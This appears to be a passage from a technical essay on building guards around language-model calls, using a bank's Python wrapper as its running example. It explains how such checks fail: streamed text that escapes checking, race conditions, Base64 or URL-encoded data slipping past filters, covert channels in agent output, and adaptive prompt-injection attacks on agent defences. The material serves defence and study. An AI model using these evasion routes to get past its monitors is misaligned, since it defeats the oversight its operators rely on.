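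A program can reach a protected resource indirectly, without using the obvious operation. A program that can't open any file can still create one by crashing, because Unix may save the contents of its memory to disk. Two confined programs can also cooperate. Suppose only the first can read secret files and only the second can use the network. If the first opens a file and passes its descriptor to the second, the second can send out the contents. In the bank's program, `report` might upload a file of customer records, and `chat` might then send a prompt that refers to the file only by its identifier. A search of the prompt would find no customer records, even though the model can read them.

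Garfinkel's example of a badly chosen subset concerns symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. A program could change a link after Janus had approved it, so the project considered several bans. Banning links to forbidden files failed because such links might already exist, and the program could rename them. Banning the creation and renaming of links failed because the program could rename a directory that contained one. Refusing to open links at all failed because the kernel option for this applied only to the last part of a file's name, and an earlier part could also be a link. Garfinkel concluded that such bans couldn't solve the problem in general.

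A programmer who starts with `ForwardingGuard` and bans operations one at a time is likely to keep finding routes that the bans miss. If the wrapper blocks `batches`, a caller can start a batch with `client.post`. If it also blocks `post`, the caller can use `with_options` to get an unwrapped copy of the client that has both. A wrapper that allows only a short list of reviewed operations avoids this problem, because the programmer doesn't have to anticipate each route.

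Refusing a call can do damage. Some Unix services start with full privileges and then call `setuid` to give them up. Garfinkel found that several common services don't check whether this call succeeded, so if a monitor refuses it, the service continues with full privileges. On Solaris, a monitor could report a refusal only as an interrupted call, so some programs retried forever.

A guard at the HTTP client could cause similar confusion by returning a made-up server error. OpenAI's library would treat the refusal as a temporary fault and retry the request twice, and the programmer might think the supplier had an outage. Raising an error such as `Refused` from the hook is better, because the library passes errors from hooks to the caller unchanged. For programs that hold conversations, OpenAI warns against adding a user's message to the history before the guardrails have passed it, since a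 blocked message would be sent again with every later turn. If the guard checks the whole history, it would instead refuse every later turn because of that message.

Garfinkel's remaining class is race conditions, in which something changes between the check and the use. For example, a confined program asks to open `/tmp/foo`, and Janus reads the name and approves it. Before the kernel reads the name, another process sharing the program's memory changes it to `/etc/shadow`, which holds the system's hashed passwords. Janus prevented this by copying the name into the kernel's memory before checking it, which took up about a quarter of its kernel code. Python programs can have the same fault. If a wrapper searches a list of messages and then passes that same list to the client, another part of the program can add a customer's record in between, and the client will send it unchecked.

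## Whether the check governs what is sent and shown

Forbidden text can still get out when a call goes through the wrapper and the check runs. The verdict may come after the text has already gone out, or the check may have examined something other than what the wrapper sent.

### One operation, two behaviours

A model writes its reply one token at a time. A program can wait for the whole reply or ask for streaming, in which the server sends each piece of text as the model produces it. In OpenAI's library, the caller requests streaming by adding `stream=True` to an ordinary `create` call. The method's name and other arguments stay the same, but the call returns almost at once, before the model has written most of the reply. It returns an object that supplies the text as it arrives.

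The reply check in `GuardedModel` needs finished text. Suppose the bank's client also accepts `stream=True`, and the programmer lets the wrapper's `complete` forward it. `has_account_number(reply)` then receives a stream object instead of text. Depending on how the programmer wrote the search, it either raises an error or searches a description of the object, such as `<Stream object>`, and finds no account number. In the second case, the wrapper returns the stream and the customer reads whatever the model writes. The wrapper could collect the whole stream before searching it, but then the caller waits as long as it would without streaming.

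According to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, its guarded client by default waits for every guardrail to finish before the program receives any output. With `stream=True`, text goes to the user immediately while the output guardrails run in parallel, and OpenAI warns that violating content "may briefly appear before guardrails trigger". An interface can remove the text from the screen once a guardrail trips, but the user may already have read or copied it, and a program that acts on each piece as it arrives may already have acted.

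Portkey's gateway, a service that receives model calls and forwards them to suppliers, delivers its verdicts even later. According to its guide, last changed in July 2026, the gateway streams the whole reply to the program, runs the output checks on the assembled text, and sends the verdict in one extra piece after the end of the stream. Portkey can retry or refuse a call when the reply isn't streamed, but it does neither for a streamed reply, so the program has to read the verdict and decide what to do. By default the program doesn't receive the verdict, because the extra piece departs from OpenAI's format and Portkey sends it only if the request sets a particular header to `false`. If a bank switched on an output check and changed nothing else, the check would run on every streamed reply without affecting any of them.

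When Amazon Bedrock, a service for running models, streams a response, it scans each piece before sending it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes this as the default. A programmer can instead choose an asynchronous mode, which sends each piece immediately and blocks only what comes after a violation. That mode can't mask sensitive information, presumably because the text has already been sent.

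### Checking a reply in chunks

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks, which it calls rails, to language model programs, can send text to the user before or after checking it. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the toolkit by default collects 200 tokens, runs the output rails on them, and then collects the next 200. The `stream_first` setting controls the order. It defaults to `True`, which sends each chunk to the user before the rails have run on it. If a rail then blocks the chunk, the stream ends with an error, but the user already has the text.

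NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, a blog post that recommends the feature, is inconsistent about this. It says that checking by chunk keeps unsafe content out of partial replies, but it also warns that objectionable text might already have reached the user and leaves the caller to deal with it. The warning is the accurate description, because the post's own example sets `stream_first: True`.

Streaming is attractive because users see text sooner. In 2025 NVIDIA timed 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and its *Working with Streaming Output* gives a mean wait for the first token of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without. The longest waits were 0.93 and 7.42 seconds. But NVIDIA ran the streaming test with `stream_first: True`, so 0.55 seconds is the wait for unchecked text. With `stream_first: False`, the user would have to wait for the model to generate up to 200 tokens and for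 the rails to check them, and NVIDIA's comparison does not include that setting.

Setting `stream_first` to `False` takes care of forbidden strings that lie inside one chunk. Strings that cross from one chunk into the next need something more, so the toolkit keeps the last 50 tokens of each chunk and puts them in front of the next one when it runs the rails. The rails therefore examine these windows:

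tokens 1–200, then 151–400, then 351–600, and so on.

A forbidden string that crosses the boundary between tokens 200 and 201 fits inside the window 151–400 if it starts at token 151 or later. If it starts earlier, neither window contains all of it, because the window 1–200 lacks its end and the window 151–400 lacks its beginning. The shortest such string occupies tokens 150–201, so the check can miss a string of 52 tokens, but some window always contains the whole of a string of up to 51.

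In general, with *k* new tokens per chunk and *c* carried over, the guaranteed length is *c* + 1. If a longer string of *L* tokens is equally likely to start anywhere, the chance that no window contains all of it is

(*L* − *c* − 1) / *k*,

up to a maximum of 1. NVIDIA's documentation suggests two alternatives to the default, one for low latency and one for safety, and they differ a good deal:

| Settings | New tokens (*k*) | Carried tokens (*c*) | Longest string always examined whole | Chance of missing a 100-token string |
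|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 200 | 50 | 51 | 24.5% |
| Low latency | 50 | 20 | 21 | 100% |
| Safety first | 300 | 75 | 76 | 8% |

An account number takes only a few tokens, so all three settings would catch one, but a search for word-for-word copies of a confidential clause would miss many. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the carried tokens let a rail evaluate a complete sentence when it spans two chunks. This is true of most sentences, but some in the bank's terms and conditions may be too long. The token counts are also approximate, because the toolkit counts each piece of text that arrives from the stream as one token, according to *nemoguardrails.rails.llm.buffer*, a page of NVIDIA's code reference. A window therefore covers more text if the supplier packs several tokens into one piece.

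Part of a forbidden string can leak even when `stream_first` is `False` and a window contains the whole string. Suppose the model writes the account number 12345678 as three tokens, `123`, `456` and `78`, and a chunk ends after `456`. The rails find only six digits in a row, so they let the chunk through to the customer. The next window contains all eight digits and the rails block the rest, but the customer already has the first six digits, which leaves only 100 possibilities for the last two.

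A fixed check can avoid this, because its programmer knows how much text a match needs. The bank's wrapper only has to hold back any digits at the end of what it has received:

```
    def stream(self, prompt):
        if has_account_number(prompt):
            raise Refused("account number in prompt")
        held = ""
        for piece in self.inner.stream(prompt):
            held += piece
            if has_account_number(held):
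                raise Refused("account number in reply")
            safe = held.rstrip("0123456789")
            yield safe
            held = held[len(safe):]
        yield held
```

`yield` delivers a piece of text to the caller, and `held` is the text received but not yet delivered. After each search, the wrapper delivers everything except any digits at the end. It holds those until a non-digit follows or the reply ends, because until then they could become part of an account number. It never holds back more than seven characters, which a customer would hardly notice.

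No such limit exists for a learned guard that looks for harmful advice, because the harm may build up over several sentences. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds back one sentence at a time. At the end of each sentence, its guard rereads the whole reply so far while the model writes the next sentence, so a harmful passage isn't split between checks. The guard detected 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. In the other 9.5% of unsafe replies, the user would have received at least two sentences. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to predict from a partial reply whether the rest is likely to be harmful.

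### Checks that run beside the model

A check on the prompt can also come too late to stop it from being sent. In OpenAI's guarded client, preflight guardrails run before the model call, but input guardrails run at the same time. The Agents SDK also runs input guardrails during the call, unless the programmer sets `runInParallel` to `false`.

Running them together saves time. If a guard takes half a second and the model takes three, the caller waits 3 seconds instead of 3.5. (The figures are invented.)

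When a guardrail runs alongside the agent, the prompt has probably reached the server by the time the guardrail trips. OpenAI warns that the model may already have used tokens, which cost money, or run tools. For example, the agent might have cancelled an order, and the guardrail's error wouldn't restore it. OpenAI's guide to guardrails and approvals calls this "speculative work". If starting the agent would be too expensive or risky, OpenAI recommends a blocking guardrail, which finishes its check before the agent starts.

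The bank's search belongs in preflight because the harm is done when an account number reaches another company. A search that runs in parallel may detect the leak too late to prevent it. Running it in parallel would also save almost no time, since searching an ordinary prompt for eight digits takes far less than a millisecond. Parallel checks make more sense for learned guards, which are often slow model calls themselves, and for policies about what the user may see rather than what the supplier may receive.

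### When the check breaks down

When a check returns no verdict, OpenAI's guarded client fails open by default, as noted earlier. According to an October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the filter for OpenAI models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, also failed open. If the filter was down or too slow, the request went ahead without it. The response still had status code 200, which means success. The only sign of trouble was an error message in the `content_filter_result` field, so a program that didn't read that field would treat the reply as filtered.

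Failing open is easiest to defend when breakdowns are rare and unrelated to what the prompts contain. Suppose the bank makes 10,000 calls a day, the check breaks down on 0.1% of them, and 1% of prompts contain an account number. Failing open would leak one such prompt every ten days on average, while failing closed would refuse ten calls a day, nearly all of them harmless. On these invented figures, the bank should fail closed if one leak harms it more than 99 needless refusals do, which is surely the case for a bank.

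Failing open is riskier if callers can make the check fail. Someone could send prompts long enough to make the check time out, and so choose which prompts go unchecked. Even without an attacker, the prompts that crash a check tend to be very long or in an unexpected format, and those most need checking. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends failing closed if the review of an action times out or becomes unavailable.

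`GuardedModel` fails closed only as long as nobody catches its errors. A programmer tired of crashes in `has_account_number` might add code that logs the error and continues. This would look like a reliability fix, but it would make the guard fail open.

### Changes between the check and the call

A check can finish in time and reach the right verdict but still not govern the call if the data changes before the wrapper sends it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. Garfinkel described it as one of the race conditions in Janus, and Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007) showed how easily an attacker can exploit it.

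Watson studied wrappers that check a program's system calls before the kernel runs them. When a program asks to use a network address, it gives the kernel only the address's location in its memory. The wrapper copies the address from that location and checks the copy. If the wrapper approves, the kernel makes its own copy from the same location and uses that. After the wrapper makes its copy and before the kernel does, another process that shares the memory can replace a permitted address with a forbidden one.

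In one toolkit, this gap often lasted between 5,000 and 15,000 processor cycles, or roughly 2 to 5 microseconds on Watson's 3.2 GHz machine, but the attacks still succeeded every time. On a computer with a single processor, an attacker could lengthen the gap by forcing part of the data out to disk, so that the kernel had to wait for it. Of the toolkit's 23 wrappers, 16 had at least one fault of this kind. A wrapper that only counted system calls was safe, because it relied on the call's number, and the wrapper and the kernel use the same copy of that number. Watson also made one tool log a false command line while the kernel ran the real one.

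These wrappers appeared to meet Anderson's requirements because they ran inside the kernel, ran on every system call, and were fairly small. Watson calls their similarity to a reference monitor "deceptively appealing".

The shared message list described earlier has the same fault, because the caller still has a reference to the list that the wrapper forwards. In `chat`, for example, a background task might add the customer's record to the conversation just after the wrapper has searched it, leaking the record without any attacker being involved. With a fixed check, the gap between checking and sending is so short that the leak would be rare and probably hard to reproduce. The gap grows to seconds if the wrapper waits for a learned guard, or if the client rebuilds the request from the same list for each retry.

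The remedy is to copy the messages, check the copy, and send that same copy. Leaving out the check on the reply:

```
    def complete(self, messages):
        snapshot = deepcopy(messages)
        for message in snapshot:
            if has_account_number(message["content"]):
                raise Refused("account number in prompt")
        return self.inner.complete(snapshot)
```

`deepcopy` copies the list and every message in it, and the caller never gets a reference to the result. If the background task adds the record during the copying, the copy may include it, in which case the search covers it. Python's `list(messages)` would not be enough, because it makes a new list of the same message objects, so a change to a message's text would appear in both lists.

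If other wrappers run between the guard and the client, they can still alter the guard's copy of the request, so the team also has to make that copy immutable. The simplest way is to run the check in the HTTP client's hook, where the request body is already a `bytes` object, which Python code can't ordinarily modify. Watson describes a similar design for kernels, in which the program passes all its arguments in one bundle and the wrapper inspects the same values that the kernel uses.

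Freezing the values doesn't help if what they refer to can change, a case Watson treats separately. Some model APIs accept the web address of an image in place of the image. If the wrapper downloads the image, approves it and forwards the address, the supplier's server downloads the image again, and the owner of the site can serve a different one. To prevent this, the wrapper has to send the image it checked instead of the address.

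Agents leave longer gaps because they work in steps. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Lilienthal and Hong took 66 tasks from AgentDojo that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, the agent reads something, such as a calendar, and later acts on the assumption that it hasn't changed. Merging pairs of tools so that a single call did both steps cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in their test environment, which is still thousands of times longer than the shortest gaps that Watson exploited. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that later work found the same fault in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its action.

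### Images, encodings and unread fields

Even when the wrapper sends exactly the data it checked, the model may extract information that the check missed. Suppose a customer uploads a photograph of a letter that contains an account number. The wrapper searches only the text of the request, finds no account number, and forwards the text and the photograph to the model, which reads the number from the photograph. A hook that skips images to avoid false alarms leaves the same gap.

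Encoded text has a similar effect. In base64, the account number 12345678 becomes `MTIzNDU2Nzg=`, which contains a single digit, and a capable model can decode it. The same problem arises with replies. In one prompt attack that Microsoft lists, the attacker asks the model to "only talk in URL encoding", in which the digit 1 can become `%31`. An account number written this way would never have more than two digits in a row.

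A check may also read only part of the conversation. The filter in Microsoft's 2024 documentation looked for hate, violence and similar risks only in the latest user message, although the model reads all the messages. It could search documents for hidden instructions, but only if the program put tags around them and rewrote special characters so that the filter could parse the text. If a programmer forgot the tags, the model would still read the document, but the filter would not search it for hidden instructions. The *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* from Kong, which makes gateway software, has one setting for which parts of the conversation to check and another for whether to check prompts, replies or both. By default, it checks only prompts.

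An example in OpenAI's documentation guards a tool by searching its `text` argument for `sk-`, the start of an OpenAI secret key. This works for the example tool because it has no other argument. If a programmer copied the check to a tool that also took a `notes` argument, the check would miss a key in `notes`. If the second tool had no `text` argument, the check would allow every call.

The bank's wrapper can close most of these gaps by building the request itself. It copies only the parts it can search into a new request, and refuses the call if anything is left over, such as an image or an unfamiliar field. If customers need to send photographs of letters, the bank can extract the text with character-recognition software on its own machines and send only that text to the model. The model then doesn't receive the layout or the signature, but the check and the model work from the same characters.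 Eight digits encoded in Base64 still get through, because the search doesn't match the encoded text and the model can decode it.

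## What a fixed check can decide

Even if every call the bank makes to the model goes through the check, an account number encoded in Base64 still reaches the model because the rule inside the check doesn't catch it. Showing that the check ran on every call therefore doesn't show that no harmful text passed.

The guard in Frost's *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) searches streamed replies for pairs of fixed patterns and withholds the piece of text that completes a pair. It keeps its place in each pattern from one piece to the next, and Frost proved that it withholds the same piece as a guard that rereads the whole reply each time. Versions in Python and TypeScript matched that slower method in all 101,653 test cases. But Frost adds that "conformance does not measure harm recall." The tests don't measure how much harmful text the patterns miss, and a guard that blocked only a harmless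 word could pass the same kind of test.

### Policies that a refusing wrapper can enforce

Some policies are beyond a wrapper like `GuardedModel` however well the programmer writes the rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it before a forbidden one. They can enforce only safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens. More exactly, let *P* be the set of permitted runs of a program. *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite beginning such that

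no continuation of that beginning is in *P*.

A monitor has no information about a program's future steps. If a run breaks the policy so far, the program might end at that point, so the monitor can't let it continue on the chance that a later step will fix the violation. The monitor also has to refuse a forbidden run after a finite number of steps. It can therefore enforce a policy only if every forbidden run has a definite point after which no later step can make the run acceptable.

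In Schneider's main example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and blocks all messages in the second. The bank could likewise forbid a feature to send prompts once it has read a customer's record. `GuardedModel` can enforce this with a flag, as long as every read of a record sets it. FORGE's rules about secret data and outside addresses are also of this type.

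`GuardedModel` can't enforce the policy that every prompt from `chat` eventually gets a reply from the model. However long `chat` has waited, the reply might still come, so the policy never fails at a definite moment. A deadline of 30 seconds would turn the policy into a safety property, but the wrapper still couldn't enforce it, because refusing a prompt doesn't stop the 30 seconds from passing.

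Some policies limit what an outsider can infer from an output. Suppose the nightly digest must reveal nothing about whether a certain customer has defaulted. Whether a digest that mentions twelve late payments breaks this policy depends on what it would have contained if the customer's status were different. A monitor observes only the actual run, so it can't make that comparison. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as keeping all payment data out of the digest, but that would also block harmless digests.

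### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), showed that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can also suppress and insert actions. They call such monitors edit automata. An edit automaton can hold back an action while appearing to accept it, then release it once the whole sequence is valid. Its output must obey the policy, and it must leave a run that already obeys the policy unchanged.

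Suppose the bank requires a log entry after every batch of prompts. A monitor that can only refuse can't enforce this, because the program might still write the entry later. An edit automaton can hold the batch until the program writes the entry and then release both in order. If the program crashes first, no prompt has left the bank. The wrapper could instead insert the entry itself, but if the program was about to write its own, the log would end up with two.

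The technique works only if the program doesn't need the result in the meantime. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email and then wait for the response. Most model calls have the same problem, since `chat` can't continue without the reply. The bank could hold back a batch whose replies the program collects the next day, but not an ordinary call to `complete`.

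*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves a similar limit for guards on agents. A guard that must decide before each irreversible payment can't ensure that every payment is eventually confirmed without also blocking payments that would have been confirmed. Inserting actions is easier to apply. For agents that use MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an edit automaton that inserts a request for the user's consent before a risky operation.

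### Listed actions and meanings

A monitor has to compute a verdict, and for some policies no algorithm can, even if the policy is a safety property. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out which policies an algorithm can decide. They use "guard" for a program that judges a finished text and "monitor" for one that judges another program's actions as they happen.

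A trace is the sequence of actions so far. The policy is a set of forbidden finite traces, called Bad, and once a trace is in Bad, so is every continuation of it. Before each action, the monitor either stops the program or lets the action happen. A monitor is sound if it never lets a trace become forbidden, permissive if it never stops a permitted one, and exact if it is both. Stopping everything is sound and stopping nothing is permissive, so only exactness is hard. The theorem is that

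an exact monitor exists if and only if Bad is decidable,

which means that some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether a given trace is in Bad.

If an algorithm can decide whether any finite trace is forbidden, a monitor can run it before each action. Conversely, an exact monitor can be used to decide any finite trace by checking the first action, then the first two, and so on to the end. The trace is permitted if the monitor allows every step and forbidden if it stops at any of them. When Bad is undecidable, every monitor makes infinitely many mistakes. If a monitor made only finitely many, a programmer could correct them with a table of exceptions and obtain an algorithm that decides Bad, which is impossible.

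A parallel theorem covers guards on text, assuming that the model could produce any finite string.

Forbidding a listed action is easy, because the monitor only has to compare the next action with the list. Judging a text by what it will do is much harder. Suppose the model writes programs for the bank, and the bank forbids any program that would delete a customer record. Someone could write a program that runs any chosen computation and then deletes a record, so that the deletion happens only if the computation finishes. A guard that always judged such programs correctly from their text could therefore determine which computations finish. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve it. A monitor can avoid the problem by waiting until the program tries to delete a record and then blocking the deletion.

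`GuardedModel` can't wait in this way if the harm lies in the text itself, because delivering the text is the action. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor must then decide whether the text is forbidden before delivering it, which is no easier than the guard's task.

Guards on text can still work despite the theorem. Real replies have a maximum length, so the forbidden ones are finite in number and an exact guard exists in principle, even if only as an impossibly large table. The theorem also doesn't measure how often mistakes occur in use, so a guard that would misjudge infinitely many texts might still rarely make a mistake. For "no medical advice", the more immediate difficulty is that nobody has defined exactly which texts count, and the theorem applies only to a defined set. Given such a set, it applies to trained classifiers too, since they are also algorithms.

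### Four checks for the bank

The table compares four fixed checks that the bank might put in `GuardedModel`.

| Check | What it guarantees | Effect of a paraphrase | Effect of an encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length: at most 4,000 characters | No longer text passes | None | None |
| Schema: one of six categories, urgent or not | Only 12 different replies can pass | None, as there is no free text | At most 3.6 hidden bits per reply |
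| Pattern: no eight digits in a row | No text with eight digits in a row passes | Spelling out the digits defeats it | Base64 can defeat it |
| Word list for "no medical advice" | No text with a listed word passes | Defeats it | Defeats it |

The length limit is exact because the policy and the rule are the same. It controls little besides the size of a prompt, since 4,000 characters can hold 444 account numbers separated by spaces. A caller can also get around it by splitting a long document across several calls, unless the wrapper keeps a running total. Ray shows that software can determine whether rules built from simple running totals, such as a daily cap on payments to each recipient, could ever refuse anything. With more flexible counters, no algorithm can determine this for every set of rules.

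A schema specifies the fields of a message and their permitted values. Here the model sorts letters of complaint into six categories and marks each as urgent or not, which allows 6 × 2 = 12 replies. Each reply can carry at most log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits. There are 10⁸ possible account numbers, so a model would need at least eight replies to leak one, leaving aside signals in their timing. The wrapper has to build a fresh reply from the two values, because the spacing or field order of the original could carry additional information.

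If the programmer adds a free-text field called `summary`, this limit disappears and the schema guarantees only the shape of the reply. With or without that field, the schema doesn't guarantee that the reply is true, so a reply that marks an urgent letter "not urgent" passes.

The digit search follows its own rule more closely than it follows the bank's policy. The wrapper allows "One two three four five six seven eight" but blocks 20261205, the date 5 December 2026. If the rule ignores spaces, it catches "1234 5678" but also blocks more telephone numbers. Comparing each match with a list of real account numbers would remove most false alarms, but it wouldn't catch numbers written as words.

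To block medical advice, a programmer might ban drug names and words such as "dose" and "diagnosis". This check would miss advice such as "Take two of the white tablets before bed" and block harmless replies such as "We were sorry to hear about your diagnosis". A longer list would catch more advice but also block more harmless replies. The programmer can get a guarantee by changing the policy so that the model only chooses among replies a person has approved. The check is then a schema instead of a word list, and the model can no longer write anything new.

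### Reducing what a message can hide

A fixed check can limit the hidden content of a message without interpreting the message. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, assumes that an attacker already controls what an agent tries to send. The message goes to an approved address and looks ordinary, but it encodes a secret in details such as invisible characters, look-alike letters, spacing or the choice between synonyms.

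Metere's monitor rewrites each message in a standard form, for example by replacing look-alike letters with ordinary ones and putting fields in a fixed order, so that these details no longer depend on the sender. It also keeps a budget of suspicious bits for each destination. A Base64 string of *n* characters counts as up to 6*n* bits, and once the budget runs out, the monitor can delay or cancel further suspicious messages.

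To test this, Metere built fifteen encoders with matching decoders and measured how much information survived. If *X* is a hidden bit and *Y* is the bit that the receiver recovers, the measure is their mutual information,

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*,*y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*,*y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. For random bits it equals 1 if the receiver always recovers the right bit and 0 if the receiver is only guessing.

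With default settings, the monitor cut the capacity of the text channels by 60.2% on average. It removed everything hidden in invisible characters, look-alike letters and field order, but only logged what was hidden in spacing, punctuation, synonyms or Base64. With every stage enforcing, it cut the capacity of all the text channels tested to zero. Metere doesn't make this the default because the stricter stages could damage tables, code and attached data. Across text, images and sound, the capacity of fourteen of the fifteen encoders fell to zero. The remaining encoder uses the overall brightness of images, which the monitor limits to 3 bits per image by allowing only eight levels.

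These zeros apply to the encoders that Metere built, and a new encoder might survive. An agent can also always convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message. Still, the bank could use the idea to improve its digit search. If the wrapper first converts look-alike digits to ordinary ones, the search can match them. The wrapper would then have to send the converted text, not the original.

### Fixed checks against attackers who adapt

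A defence may do well against a fixed set of attacks but fail once attackers know how it works. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite an earlier study in which adaptive attacks beat most of twelve defences more than 90% of the time. Those defences train or instruct the model, or screen text for malicious instructions. Narisetty and colleagues examine whether deterministic checks on an agent's actions hold up better.

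Progent compares the name and arguments of each tool call with written rules. It was tested with an agent that used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on AgentDojo tasks in banking, Slack and office work. A language model writes Progent's rules and can widen them during a task. The adaptive attack therefore targeted that model by presenting the malicious action as routine and already approved. The figures are averages over three runs.

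| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded: banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attacks that succeeded: Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attacks that succeeded: office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks that succeeded: mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed: mean | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average, but it may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. Results on the office tasks can't show which defence works better, because the agent ignored the planted instructions even with no defence. Progent also needed about fifteen times as many model calls, and the agent completed many fewer tasks with it. The result is encouraging for deterministic checks, but it comes from one small model and one style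 of attack.

A deterministic check offers less protection if the model that writes its rules reads the attacker's text. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) found that no adaptive attack succeeded against a policy that was in place before the attack began. When a language model selected the policy instead, attacks succeeded in around 10% of banking scenarios.

Narisetty and colleagues didn't test attacks that use only permitted actions. In such an attack, the check applies its rule correctly but the rule allows the harmful action, so running the check more reliably wouldn't prevent it. *SecureClaw* (2026) found four cases like this among 629 attacked AgentDojo runs. In three, the agent was allowed to take the type of action it took, but the attacker had chosen the target. In the fourth, a permission was too broad for the task.

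Other failures do come from gaps in mediation. In one test of FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues attribute 36 successful attacks to final answers that FORGE didn't check, and only three to a gap in the policy. A team has to sort its failures this way before fixing them, since a better rule wouldn't have stopped the 36, nor wider coverage the three.

### Written rules and trained judges

A fixed check is attractive because people can establish in advance what it will do. In *Tether* (2026), developers write an agent's policy in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They can then prove, for example, that the policy never allows network access after the agent reads a sensitive file. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that its system resisted all 735 attacks with each of four models. With its policies off, the system resisted between 425 and 621. The paper argues that sound deterministic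 defences have no false negatives "relative to the enforced policy".

That qualification is also the main objection, because the guarantee doesn't cover anything the policy misses. Strict policies can also reduce the number of tasks completed. With Claude Opus 4.8, the same system completed 312 tasks under attack with its policies on and 557 with them off. But *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a case in which deterministic checks raised task success by blocking actions that would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to finish.

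A learned guard can recognise the sentence about white tablets as medical advice, which no practical word list will do, but its errors are hard to predict. Ray had 23 models judge 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, some legitimate and some malicious. The probability that a model rated a random malicious instruction as more suspicious than a random legitimate one ranged from 66% to 86%. Adding a short, false claim of approval made 8 of 11 models miss 20 to 60 percentage points more of the malicious instructions. When Ray put one learned guard in front of a working agent, successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but the guard blocked 78% of the agent's calls.

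These tests mostly measured judgement without context, and context helps a capable model. Another of Ray's tests paired an action requested by a user with the same action requested by untrusted text. A 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised version as more suspicious in 96.7% of pairs, and a 3-billion-parameter model did so in 56.1%. A learned guard can therefore improve as models do, without the manual additions a word list needs to improve.

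For medical advice, the bank is better off with a learned guard that has a measured error rate than with a fixed check that can only give guarantees about words. For account numbers, a fixed check is guaranteed to catch the most common form, and a learned guard can look for other forms. Schneider's analysis implies that combining the two is safe if each can only refuse, because together they enforce every rule that either enforces alone. If the learned guard can also rewrite text, for instance to remove medical advice, it might introduce eight digits, so the fixed check for digits has to run last.

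## Making the wrapper unavoidable inside a program

A better check, whether fixed or learned, affects only the calls that go through the wrapper. Other code in the bank's Python program can still bypass the wrapper by finding the client or creating another one. Some programming languages prevent both, so there a dozen-line wrapper can be the only route to the model. For more common languages, compilers or tools that analyse a program before it runs offer partial substitutes.

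### How code gains a reference

In an object-capability language, code can use an object only if it holds a reference to it. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, lists every way to get one. Two objects may already be connected when the program starts. After that, there are three ways:

- Creation: an object that creates another gets the first reference to it.
- Endowment: an object that creates another can supply it with references that the creator already holds.
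- Introduction: an object that holds references to two others can send one of them a reference to the other.

Miller summarizes the rule as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references links two parts of a program, neither part can create one. If a single object links them, they can affect each other only as that object's code allows.

Suppose the bank's start-up code creates the client, passes it to `GuardedModel`, and keeps no other reference to it. The start-up code then passes the wrapper to `chat`, `report` and `summarise`. `report` can get the client only from something that already holds it, and only the wrapper and the client library do. To check that every call to the model goes through the wrapper, the bank has to read the wrapper, the client library and a few lines of start-up code. In ordinary Python it would have to read the whole program, because any line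 could open a new path to the model.

The rule holds only if the language removes certain abilities. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), give three examples: forging a reference, reading another object's private state directly, and changing variables that the whole program shares. C++ lets a program forge a reference by turning a number into a pointer. In Java and Smalltalk, a class can have shared variables that any code may change. Joe-E, a restricted version of Java, requires such variables to be constant. E, the language Miller and Shapiro use for their code examples, follows the object-capability rules throughout.

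Text is an exception, because code may be able to work out a piece of text that nobody passed to it. Miller and Shapiro mention private keys as an example. The bank's API key is also text, so even E wouldn't stop code from copying it. But code with the key still needs a network connection to call the language model. In the object-capability model, a program affects the outside world only through special objects called devices, and it needs references to those too.

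### The caretaker

A reference gives its holder full and permanent use of an object. To grant less, a programmer passes a wrapper instead. Miller and Shapiro illustrate this with the caretaker, which grants access that the programmer can later withdraw. They simplified it from a 1974 design by David Redell. Translated from E into Python, it looks like this:

```
def make_caretaker(target):
    def caretaker(operation, *arguments):
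        if target is None:
            raise Refused("access withdrawn")
        return getattr(target, operation)(*arguments)

    def revoke():
        nonlocal target
        target = None

    return caretaker, revoke
```

Suppose the bank wants `report` to have the client only while it writes the nightly digest:

1. The start-up code calls `make_caretaker(client)`. This creates two functions that share the variable `target`, which no other code can reach under E's rules.
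2. The start-up code passes `caretaker` to `report` and keeps `revoke`.
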